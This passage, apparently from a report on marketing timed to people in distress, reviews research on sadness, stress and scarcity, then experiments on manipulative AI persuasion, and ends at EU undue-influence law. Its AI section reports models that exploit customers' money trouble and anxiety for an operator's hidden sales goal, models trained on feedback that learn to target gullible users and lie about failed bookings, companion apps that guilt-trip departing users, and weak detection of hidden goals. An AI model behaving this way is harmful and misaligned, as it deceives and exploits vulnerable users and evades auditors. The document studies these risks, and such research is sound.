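In *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, Lerner, Li and Weber (2013) put volunteers in a sad or neutral mood and had them choose between money now and more money in three months. To avoid the wait, the median sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less than the median neutral one. For example, if the median neutral participant would accept $60 today, the median sad one would accept about $40 to $52. Disgusted participants were no more impatient than neutral ones, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the result. In the third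 experiment, sadness made people want something immediately but did not make them more impatient in general.

Sad people also seem to spend more freely. In 2004 Jennifer Lerner, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that sad people would pay more for an item than people in a neutral mood, and *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (2018) reports a successful replication. The replication is reassuring because one could reasonably have expected sad people to see everything for sale more negatively and offer less for it. One proposed explanation is that sadness makes people focus on themselves and what they have lost, and that buying something feels like replacing it.

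These experiments are hard to apply to the bank's annuity. If sadness makes the widow want money now, she should be less inclined to swap a lump sum for payments spread over decades. Her greater willingness to spend would make her more inclined to buy the annuity, but the experiments on spending used cheap everyday goods, and people don't choose an annuity the way they choose a water bottle. Taken at face value, the research on sadness gives more reason to worry about a bank that offers the widow an instant loan than about one that sends her message B.

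A short spell of sadness in a laboratory is also a poor stand-in for bereavement. In 2015, Saavedra Pérez and colleagues reported results from the Rotterdam Study, which follows older residents of that Dutch city. People with complicated grief, the severe kind that doesn't ease with time, did slightly worse on some cognitive tests than people who weren't grieving, while people with ordinary grief did not. The comparison can't show whether the grief or the lower scores came first, and it is weak evidence about the second week after a funeral. In *Life is too short?* (2023), Liu, Shu and colleagues found that fund managers took less risk after a death in the family, holding more shares in large companies and staying closer to the market index. If widows react the same way, the guaranteed income in message B might appeal to them more than usual, but out of caution rather than impatience.

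### Acute stress

Laboratories induce stress by having people hold a hand in ice water, or give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of a panel that judges them. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 11 such studies in which participants then chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. They had expected stress to make people more impatient, but found no reliable effect either way. The average effect was 0.18 standard deviations towards patience, with a 95% confidence interval running from 0.57 towards patience to 0.20 towards impatience. The result did not depend on whether the stress was physical or social, or whether the money was real.

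An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, published in 2014, found a moderate to large link between stress and impatience. Forbes and colleagues point out that it included surveys that asked people how stressful their lives were, and that only a minority of its studies induced stress and compared the result with a control group. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a widow's stress lasts for months, and questionnaires come closer to measuring that than ice-water experiments do. But questionnaires can't show that stress causes impatience, since people who are impatient with money tend to run into debt, which is stressful.

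The research on risk is more confusing. A 2016 meta-analysis of 32 laboratory studies by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand found that stress made people somewhat more likely to take risks. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) reports no effect on risky choices about money in 120 people tested on two separate days with ice water or a harmless substitute. Participants in *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025) chose the risky option less often just after stress. The introduction to *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (2022) lists studies in which stress made men bolder and women more careful, others in which it made men more careful, and others that found no difference between the sexes. A seller who wanted to exploit stress could not use this research to decide which product to offer.

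There is stronger evidence that stress impairs cognitive control, the ability to keep to a goal and hold back a first impulse. Forbes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which acute stress reduced this ability. A stressed customer may therefore have the same tastes as before but be worse at getting through eleven pages of terms. Experiments in which people choose between two sums of money shown on a screen would hardly detect that.

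### Running short of money

The best-known evidence that money trouble impairs thinking comes from *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013). The researchers asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about a financial problem, such as how they would pay for a car repair, and then tested their abstract reasoning and cognitive control. The repair cost $150 for some shoppers and $1,500 for others. The richer half did equally well in both cases. The poorer half did as well as the rich when the repair was cheap, but about nine tenths of a standard deviation worse when it was expensive.

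Mani and colleagues also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India, who are paid once a year. Before the harvest, 78% had pawned something in the previous fortnight, compared with 4% afterwards. The same farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of ten reasoning problems before the harvest and 5.45 after. They were also more stressed before the harvest, but stress did not account for the difference in scores. Mani and colleagues suggest that worrying about money takes up attention that people need for other things.

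Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Scholten reanalysed the mall experiments in 2013, using each shopper's actual income instead of dividing shoppers into rich and poor, and could not confirm the result. They also thought the tests were too short and easy to compare the groups properly. Mani and colleagues replied that the effect held when they combined the experiments.

*Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016) reports a larger test with 3,821 Americans whose household income was $40,000 or less. Participants were randomly assigned to take a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The before-payday group typically had about a third less in their bank accounts. But the two groups did equally well on tests of memory, attention and reasoning, took similar risks and were equally consistent in their choices. This was also true of the most hard-pressed participants,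 who spent about half as much per week before payday as after it.

The two groups did differ in how they divided $500 between an earlier cheque and a later one that paid interest. When the earlier cheque would go out the same day instead of in four weeks, people surveyed before payday moved about $10.60 more into it than people surveyed after payday. This was probably because they were about to run out of cash, not because they were more impatient. People with a credit card showed no clear payday effect, and the two groups behaved alike when Carvalho and colleagues offered a choice between a short task soon and a longer one later.

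This distinction affects what is wrong with a loan offer that arrives two days before payday. If being short of money clouded the borrower's judgment, the lender would be taking advantage of a mistake. If she reasons well and simply needs the money, she is more like the driver in the snowdrift who knowingly overpays for a tow. The lender may still be exploiting her, but the case for calling it manipulation is weaker.

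Later replications have mostly gone against the broader claims about scarcity. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 published scarcity experiments online with two and a half times as many participants. In the paper as first published, before a 2022 correction, only four gave a statistically significant result, and six pointed in the opposite direction from the original. In three of the four successes, participants thought about being short of money and then made a financial or consumer decision. So the claim that feeling poor affects what people buy has survived better than the claim that it makes them think less well. O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledge, though, that online experiments can't reproduce a failed harvest.

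Results also vary by place. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (2026) describes an experiment in two regions of rural China that prompted some participants to think about urgent financial needs. In Yunnan, those participants got 54.6% of the reasoning problems right, compared with 61.5% in the group given easier problems to think about. In Shaanxi, the two groups did not differ meaningfully.

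A reanalysis has also weakened the idea that scarcity makes people borrow recklessly because they stop noticing the cost. Much of the support for that idea came from a 2012 study in which people played a video game called Angry Blueberries. "Poor" players got three shots per level and "rich" players got 15, and the poor players borrowed far more shots at high interest. But in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) noticed that players could borrow only after using up their shots, which happened to poor players on 45% of levels and to rich players on 2%. When they ran out, poor players declined to borrow 31% of the time and rich players never declined. Poor players overborrowed mainly because they ran out of shots more often.

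The people in the payday study knew when the next money would come, and the farmers knew there would be a harvest, but someone who has just been laid off faces a sudden drop in income of unknown length. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* reports a laboratory experiment that tried to separate the effect of losing income from the effect of having little. In it, a fall in income made people more impatient. If that holds outside the laboratory, the first weeks after a layoff may be a worse time to receive a loan offer than a year of equally low but stable income.

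### Whether marketing sells more to people in trouble

Even if distress changed every decision a person made, a seller would gain from choosing that moment only if it raised uplift, the extra chance of buying that comes from being contacted:

gain from timing = uplift when distressed − uplift when calm

Measuring whether distress changes how strongly a message influences people requires four groups: distressed people who get the message, distressed people who don't, calm people who get it, and calm people who don't. Few published experiments have this design.

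In *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) reviewed research on how such marketing could exploit people's weaknesses. Like earlier consumer researchers, they treat vulnerability as something anyone can experience. Its source may be internal, such as stress or inexperience, or external, such as having only an expensive shop within reach. They found survey evidence that most consumers don't understand how companies collect data about them, which would make it harder to recognise a targeted message and treat it sceptically. But they report a lack of empirical research on external circumstances and rely on industry examples, including the criticism of Uber over its knowledge of customers' phone batteries. Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, said in 2016 that people whose phones were nearly dead were more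 willing to accept a higher fare, and that Uber didn't use this to set prices. If Chen was right, Uber had measured how a small emergency affects buying more precisely than academic researchers had.

The most cited field evidence in the review comes from three Facebook advertising experiments on personality, which Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. In the largest, a beauty retailer's ads reached about 3.1 million women, some with wording meant for extraverts and some for introverts. Women whose presumed personality matched the ad were about one and a half times as likely to buy as those whose personality didn't. Only 390 of all the women reached bought anything, or about one in 8,000.

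Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a letter to the journal that the experiment had not randomised who saw which ad. Facebook's software could show each version to the people it expected to respond, so the two ads may have reached different kinds of women. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The objection seems serious for similar claims of large effects. But even if Matz and colleagues are right, extraversion lasts for decades, so their experiments can't show whether a bank should write to a widow in the second week after her loss or the sixth month.

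Gambling provides better evidence on unrequested messages because betting companies send many. *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet*, a systematic review, describes a 2018 Australian study in which 104 people who bet on horses received an average of 6.5 emails and 4.3 texts in a week. Bettors who got more messages were more likely to intend to bet, but this may be because companies write more often to people who already bet a lot.

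Rockloff, Browne and colleagues dealt with that problem in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026) by running a randomised trial with 400 regular Australian bettors who were willing to stop receiving marketing. They told about 60% of them to opt out with every betting company they used and to send proof, and gave the rest no such instruction. For two weeks in August 2023, at the height of the football season, participants reported every other day on their betting and any harm it had caused them.

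| | Marketing as usual (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Money bet over two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

There is reason to be wary of such large effects from something as simple as unsubscribing. Rockloff and colleagues excluded 151 people, more than half of those told to opt out, because they never sent proof that they had done so. People who work through the settings of several betting accounts and send in screenshots probably have more self-control than people who don't, and might have bet less anyway. Rockloff and colleagues say the exclusions may have led to minor imbalances, which seems to understate the problem, although the two groups looked similar in age, sex and severity of gambling problems. They also had no preregistered analysis plan,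 and they note that being asked to opt out may itself have given people the idea of taking a break.

The trial tested whether messages increase betting, but not whether their timing matters. Both groups bet most at weekends, though opting out of the messages reduced weekend betting. About half of the participants had a moderate or serious gambling problem, so many had a lasting vulnerability, but nobody timed the messages to a bad week. The closest evidence on timing comes from interviews that Rockloff and colleagues cite, in which gamblers described direct offers as attractive while they were betting freely, and as aggressive and triggering once they were trying to stop.

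### Real needs and old habits

Marketers have a more innocent explanation for why people respond after a life event. Most shopping is habitual, and habits tend to lapse when someone's home, commute or partner changes, even if their judgment is sound. In 1984 the marketing professor Alan Andreasen published a survey of households that linked changes such as a marriage, a move or a new job to changes in brand preferences. Duhigg's article on Target, which made this research famous, reports that newlyweds are more likely to start buying a different coffee, and people who divorce are more likely to start buying a different beer.

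Bas Verplanken and Deborah Roy tested this idea with 800 British households, half of which had recently moved. They gave some households in each half advice and small items to encourage greener habits such as saving energy, which let them compare the programme's effect on movers and non-movers. Eight weeks later, the programme had changed behaviour more among the movers, and the effect seemed to be limited to roughly the first three months after a move. Their 2016 paper is good evidence that a message can have more effect after a life event, but the message was benign and moving house is a mild misfortune at worst.

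Varying the quality of the offer might show whether a message has reached people who are ready to reconsider or people who are struggling to think. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of calm customers accept a good annuity and 0.5% accept an overpriced one. If recent widows accept the good one at 4% and the overpriced one at 1%, they are more open to offers but just as choosy. If the rates are 4% and 3.5%, they have largely stopped telling a good annuity from a bad one. A bank would have trouble justifying the sale of overpriced annuities to widows as an experiment, but it could harmlessly ask them to compare two quotes without selling either.

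### Regret

The trial of betting messages comes closer than most studies to measuring regret, because its list of harms is adapted from a standard questionnaire that covers distress, shame and regret as well as money. When people opted out, reported harm fell proportionally more than spending. In each two-day period, people who still received marketing bet A$10.30 more on average and reported 0.52 more harms, or about 5 harms for every extra A$100. Those who had opted out reported 1.5 harms per A$100. If the groups were truly comparable, the bets that the messages brought about did roughly three times as much harm per dollar as the bets people would have made anyway. That is a big assumption because some participants were excluded, and harm may not rise in proportion to money. But the calculation shows why an average satisfaction score can mislead. A company's customers may be mostly content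 even if the extra sales its messages produce do harm.

People who take out payday loans can expect to borrow again and still wish that they wouldn't. Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied borrowers in Indiana for *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022). On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70%, close to the 74% of the control group who did. They were also willing to pay extra for a reward that they would get only if they stayed out of debt, which suggests that they wanted help to stop borrowing.

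Complaints and cancellations are easier to count than regret, but they leave out many unhappy buyers. A widow can't complain about a mistake until she discovers it, and she may never find out what a better annuity would have paid. She usually can't cancel her annuity after the first few weeks either, so a low cancellation rate wouldn't show that buyers were content. Cancellations can also overstate regret, because someone may give up a sensible insurance policy when her income falls again.

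A fairer measure would compare people who bought the same product at different times. If 20% of widows who bought an annuity in the second week after the death later regretted it, and 18% of those who bought at six months did too, the product would be the main problem. If the second figure were 5%, the timing would be suspect, provided that the early buyers weren't already poorer or worse advised. Banks already record when they learned of a death, when they made a sale and whether the customer complained, but they would still have to ask customers a year later whether they would buy the product again.

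### From the laboratory to the widow

For message B, researchers have measured the individual steps in different people. Sad volunteers accepted less money to avoid a wait, bettors who stopped getting messages bet less, and households that had just moved responded more to a leaflet. The claim that a recently bereaved woman is more likely to accept an annuity, and worse at judging it, is an inference from these results. It requires extrapolating from brief moods and small sums to months of mourning and a life's savings. The inference is plausible, and severe grief may well have stronger effects than any sadness psychologists could ethically induce. But the direct evidence doesn't settle whether grief would make her more or less willing to buy.

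The bank can test the timing on its own customers, so it doesn't need the inference, and its software may already have run such a test during a routine campaign. A regulator who relies on published psychology research will usually know less about the effect of the timing than the company that chose it.

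## What experiments show about AI persuasion aimed at vulnerability

A bank's agent could tailor its message to lasting facts about the widow, such as her age and personality, or to what she is going through this week. Most experiments on personalised AI persuasion have tailored messages to lasting facts, so they are only indirect evidence about timing.

### What personal facts add

The first experiments disagreed about whether tailoring AI-written messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT tailor messages to people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the tailored messages were more influential than untailored ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language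 models*, had GPT-4 tailor political messages to each reader's attributes. They told the model to conceal that it was an AI and that it was targeting the reader, to give the targeting its best chance of working. The tailored messages were still little more persuasive than generic ones.

The best-known figure comes from debates. In a 2025 experiment with 900 participants, Francesco Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters, and gave some debaters a few demographic facts about the person they were trying to persuade. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had those facts. Its odds were 81.2% higher than those of a human without them, which is the same result in another form:

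1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

This comparison replaces a person with a machine and adds the facts at the same time. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version with 820 participants, GPT-4 without the facts also did better than humans, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. Showing that the facts made the difference requires comparing the model with and without them directly, because a clear advantage over humans in one case and an unclear one in the other isn't enough to establish it.

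*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Personalisation had only a small effect. The density of facts in a model's replies mattered much more.

Newer results are still mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes two studies comparing donation appeals tailored to the reader, generic appeals, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study. Wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both studies.

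Wrong tailoring is a risk when a system infers life events. In the invented example, the bank's detector flagged more people wrongly than rightly, and a condolence sent to a woman whose husband is alive will presumably sell less than an ordinary advertisement. A system that learns from sales would therefore tend to time its messages to the inferred event without mentioning it.

A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), argues that researchers should ask which kind of tailoring adds most, rather than whether personalisation helps, because a system that can tailor messages can always fall back on a generic one. Researchers have tried only a few kinds. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found just one study that used personalisation among those they reviewed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) comes closer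 to studying passing states, because it concerns a model that covertly adapts to people's physiological signals. But a recent death also changes what the widow needs and fears, so the small effects in politics are weak evidence about a message that draws on those needs and fears.

### Advisers with a hidden goal

The goal an operator gives a model seems to matter more than what the model knows about the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people everyday problems about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser tried to help the user, another had a hidden objective, and a third had a hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics.

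In the money problems, people who talked to an adviser with a hidden objective switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time. People who talked to the helpful adviser did so 36% of the time according to the abstract and 28% according to the results section. In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with the hidden objective and 13% with the helpful adviser. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. At least three quarters of participants in every group called their adviser helpful. In the version published in 2026, a hidden objective multiplied the odds of choosing the inferior option by five to eight.

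Sabour and colleagues also report that people with low self-esteem made more harmful choices about money. Unemployed people seemed to as well, though that result was not statistically significant. But all the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment that came closer to a real sale. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They marked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored. In some groups the sponsored books came first, and in others the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

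| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
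| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, but moving from a search page to a chatbot had little effect on its own. People chose sponsored books less often with the labels, though the difference could be due to chance. They chose them more often in conversations where the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described those books without enthusiasm. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites evidence that people often miss personalised ads in a chatbot's replies, and trust the chatbot less when it discloses them.

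The last column is a rough measure of regret. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and could decide again after learning what the chatbot had been doing. About a third kept the book at first, so a fall of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Most people stood by their choice, but they judged it within minutes and had paid nothing for the book. The researchers had also picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, whereas an annuity that a bank promotes for its profit margin might be worse than the alternatives.

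### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it changes what they think or do. The researchers ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. One group talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A second group talked to a model that had the same goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

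The researchers counted the cues in the policy conversations and found them in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two models changed people's opinions about equally often. Most outcomes in the other subjects were also similar, though in finance, for example, the model instructed to manipulate did more to strengthen opinions that people already leaned towards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion, perhaps because the model used them when people were already resisting.

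The models had the most effect in finance and the least in health. The finance task asked people to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then let them stake a small bonus on their choice. This is very different from a decision about a widow's savings, but the result gives no reason to think people are especially hard to sway about money.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it applied published methods of detecting manipulation to 1,035 conversations between people and AI advisers. Only the rating of overall persuasiveness correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.14). A bank that checked its agent's messages for guilt and false urgency would probably catch message C, because of its deadline and its remark about the widow being on her own, but it could easily miss a polite message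 that sold just as many annuities.

### When the customer mentions her trouble

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied what the user was going through, which none of the experiments above did. It tested whether 15 language models acting as customer-service assistants would use a customer's troubles to pursue a sales goal.

In their opening example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and says that money is extremely tight. When the airline set no goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the airline told it to promote the voucher, the model used the customer's best reason for refusing the voucher as a reason to accept it, writing, "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly suggest" taking the voucher.

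Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 scenarios of this kind in 12 areas, including insurance, housing and health. Their method was as follows:

1. Ask a model 20 times which of two options it recommends, and keep the scenario only if the model clearly prefers one.
2. Make the other option the operator's goal.
3. Write two versions of the customer's message that differ by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now".
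4. Collect replies with no goal, and then with the goal stated openly, stated with an order to hide it, presented as company policy, or rewarded with 100 points for each success.
5. Label whether each reply pushes the goal, and whether it exploits the customer's situation by using it as a reason or as pressure.

The pairs of sentences covered anxiety, money, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to. Of 8,100 combinations of model and scenario, 7,745 passed the first step. Each gave two replies for every mix of four situations, two versions and five instructions:

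7,745 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 619,600 replies

Two other language models labelled the replies, and two people checked a sample of 300.

It isn't enough to count how often a model exploits tight money, because a model with something to sell may use whatever the customer tells it. A customer with plenty of money may hear that she can easily afford the upgrade. The researchers therefore compared two changes:

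targeting effect = (V with goal − V without goal) − (C with goal − C without goal)

V is the share of replies that exploit the vulnerable statement, and C is the share that exploit its opposite. Suppose, with invented figures, that the goal raises V from 5% to 25% and C from 4% to 14%. The targeting effect is then (25 − 5) − (14 − 4) = 10 percentage points. In this example, the goal makes the model more exploitative towards all customers, but the increase is 10 points larger for those who are short of money.

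Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress or money trouble to promote it. In the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the goal option rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with an open one and 69.3% with the points. The targeting effects for those nine models, in percentage points, were:

| What the customer says | Open goal | Hidden goal | Goal with points |
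|---|---|---|---|
| She is too anxious to think straight | 6.7 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Money is extremely tight | 10.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| She doesn't understand these things | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| She has nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

When ordered to hide the goal, these models pushed it about half as often, but their targeting of money trouble barely changed. The open-source models stopped targeting distress, but the six commercial models still did, with an effect of 7.0 points.

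The effect also depended on the operator's goal. Distress added 14.5 points when the gowas a costlier or faster option, but only 1.7 when it was to skip some protection. Money trouble added 5.7 points in the first case and 12.7 in the second. This makes sense, since paying more can seem to make a worry go away, and skipping a precaution saves money. In one reply, a Gemini model advised an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to the emergency room.

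Models exploited a customer's statement that she had nobody to talk to no more than they exploited a statement that she had friends and family to ask. This zero difference is surprising, given how naturally message C uses the fact that the widow is alone. When models did exploit a customer's having nobody to talk to, they most often offered to be someone she could rely on.

The GPT models differed sharply. GPT-4.1-mini behaved much like the open-source models. GPT-5.4-mini pushed an openly stated goal in 31.3% of replies, but its targeting effect for money trouble was −6.7 points. In one scenario it was told to sell seat reservations costing $120, and it advised a customer short of money not to buy them for a 90-minute flight. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in no more than 2.1% of replies under any instruction. Developers can evidently prevent this behaviour, but the newest Gemini model in the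 study still had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money trouble.

### What an outsider can detect

A regulator reading a complaint would see the conversation but not the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained small text classifiers to recognise exploitation in replies from the open-source models. When a reply pushed a product, the best classifier could tell exploitation from ordinary salesmanship 79% of the time from the reply alone, and 83% of the time with the customer's message as well. Guessing would score 50%, and general-purpose language models without this training averaged 62% at most.

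The customer's message helps a classifier detect exploitation because the same reply can be exploitative when sent to one person and harmless when sent to another. The researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and looked at the replies whose label changed. A classifier that had both the message and the reply labelled 96.1% of these correctly, while one that had only the reply did no better than chance. This is a problem for auditing AI-timed outreach, because the widow has told the bank nothing. The fact that might make message B exploitative appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor would need the bank's file on her.

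Accuracy figures also overstate how well classifiers work when most replies are innocent. In one test, 9.1% of the replies were exploitative pushes. One of the better classifiers found 67.1% of them, and 65.4% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. Out of 1,000 replies, it would catch 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and raise 32 false alarms. Classifiers missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because kind replies also mention the customer's trouble.

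The classifiers also did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training. The researchers measured how often a classifier scored a random exploitative reply above a random harmless one, where guessing would again get 50%. That rate fell from 84% to 73%. Grief was not one of the four situations, so a classifier trained on this data might do poorly on messages to widows.

Even a correct finding of exploitation doesn't prove that the operator asked for it, because models sometimes push an option without being given a goal. When the operator stated its goal openly, classifiers that tried to trace a push to that goal scored about 94% on the same measure. When the operator told the model to hide the goal, the score fell to 61% for open-source models and 53% for commercial ones. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the classifiers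 on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the score for commercial models to 84%. An auditor will still do worse when a goal is hidden in a way they have never seen.

The customers in this study are invented, and each writes one message, in English, about a choice between two options, whereas a real agent could talk to someone for weeks. Nobody bought anything, so the effects measure what the models wrote, not what customers would have done, and Akbulut's results are a reason not to assume that one predicts the other. The goal was always the option that the model would not have recommended, while the bank's annuity would suit some widows.

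### Learning whom to exploit

Jiang and colleagues told their models what to sell, but a model can also learn to exploit people without such instructions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A second language model played the user and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to make replies that won approval more likely, and repeated the cycle.

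In one setting, users tell a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most approve of sound advice. A few, whose background hints that they are gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approve when it encourages them. To see where training leads, suppose that 2% of users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice:

| What the chatbot does | Share of users who approve |
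|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98% |
| Encourages everyone | 2% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 100% |

A chatbot scores highest if it can tell users who are open to exploitation from those who are not, and treats the two groups differently. In the experiments, the model learned to do this even when only 2% of users were open to exploitation, and it behaved properly with the rest.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change, probably because they lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop it. Filtering out harmful conversations worked in some settings and backfired in others. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying with the filter, but learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

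The researchers used simulated users programmed to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how often this happens in practice. But a bank that trained its agent by rewarding sales could create a similar incentive.

### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Some apps already time emotional appeals to a user's goodbye, a much smaller moment than a death in the family. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer artificial friends or partners, most of which make more money the longer people stay. Across three collections of conversations, users said goodbye before leaving in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and the share was higher in longer ones. An app that detects these farewells can time its appeal to the moment a user is about to leave.

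Researchers had GPT-4o play the user on popular companion apps, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with emotional pressure, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving so early or mentioning a selfie the user hadn't seen yet. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

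People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. If an app learns from conversation length, angry conversations would register as successes. The same tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, which gives companies a reason to stop using them.

This is good evidence that companies can automatically detect and exploit a particular moment. It doesn't show how much the timing mattered, because the experiments varied what the chatbot said when users said goodbye, not when it said it. Spending extra minutes in an app is also a much smaller loss than buying a bad annuity.

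### The missing experiment

None of these experiments timed an AI's approach to a real event in someone's life and then measured what the person bought and whether they regretted it. The book experiment recorded people's choices and second thoughts, but it wasn't timed to an event such as a bereavement. The test of customer-service assistants, which varied the customer's troubles, didn't involve real customers.

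The gap is partly due to research ethics. Sabour and colleagues excluded people at risk, Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics, and Akbulut and colleagues left research on the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work. These decisions were reasonable, but they leave the least evidence about the people AI-timed outreach would affect most.

A suitable trial would compare an AI agent with a standard letter, as well as the eighth day with six months. A bank could ask customers in advance whether they would take part, and assign each one who was later widowed at random to one of the four combinations. The researchers would compare the shares who bought:

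(agent, day 8 − letter, day 8) − (agent, six months − letter, six months)

A positive result would mean that the agent's advantage over a letter is larger when the death is recent. As in any test of timing, the researchers would also have to measure later regret and purchases from rival companies.

If about 3% of widows buy and the agent's extra advantage on the eighth day is 1.5 percentage points, the trial would need about 4,000 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage by the usual statistical standard. At the invented bank's rate of 500 bereavements a fortnight, finding 16,000 people would take about 15 months, even if everyone agreed to take part.

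A simpler trial would avoid most of the ethical difficulty by sending fewer messages. A bank that already sells to bereaved customers could pause its sales messages to a random half of them for six months, then compare after two years what each group had bought and which purchases they regretted. The Australian trial with bettors took a similar approach. The bank might lose some sales, but it would learn how many sales had depended on reaching people soon after a death.

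## Undue influence in European and common law

Courts and regulators have to judge sales like the bank's without the experiment that would show how much the timing mattered. The legal standard closest to the widow's case is undue influence, but the term has two legal meanings. In EU consumer law, it is a form of aggressive selling, and a regulator can rely on it to stop a practice aimed at thousands of people. In the contract law of England, the United States and other common-law countries, it is a ground for one person to undo a single contract.

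The difference affects what someone has to prove. A regulator can object to the bank's policy of writing on the eighth day without knowing which sales depended on the date. A widow who wants her money back has to make a case about her own purchase, and she may not know whether she would have bought the annuity in the spring.

### The European test

Under Article 2(j) of the UCPD, a trader exerts undue influence by exploiting "a position of power" over a consumer to pressure her in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. The trader doesn't have to use or threaten force.

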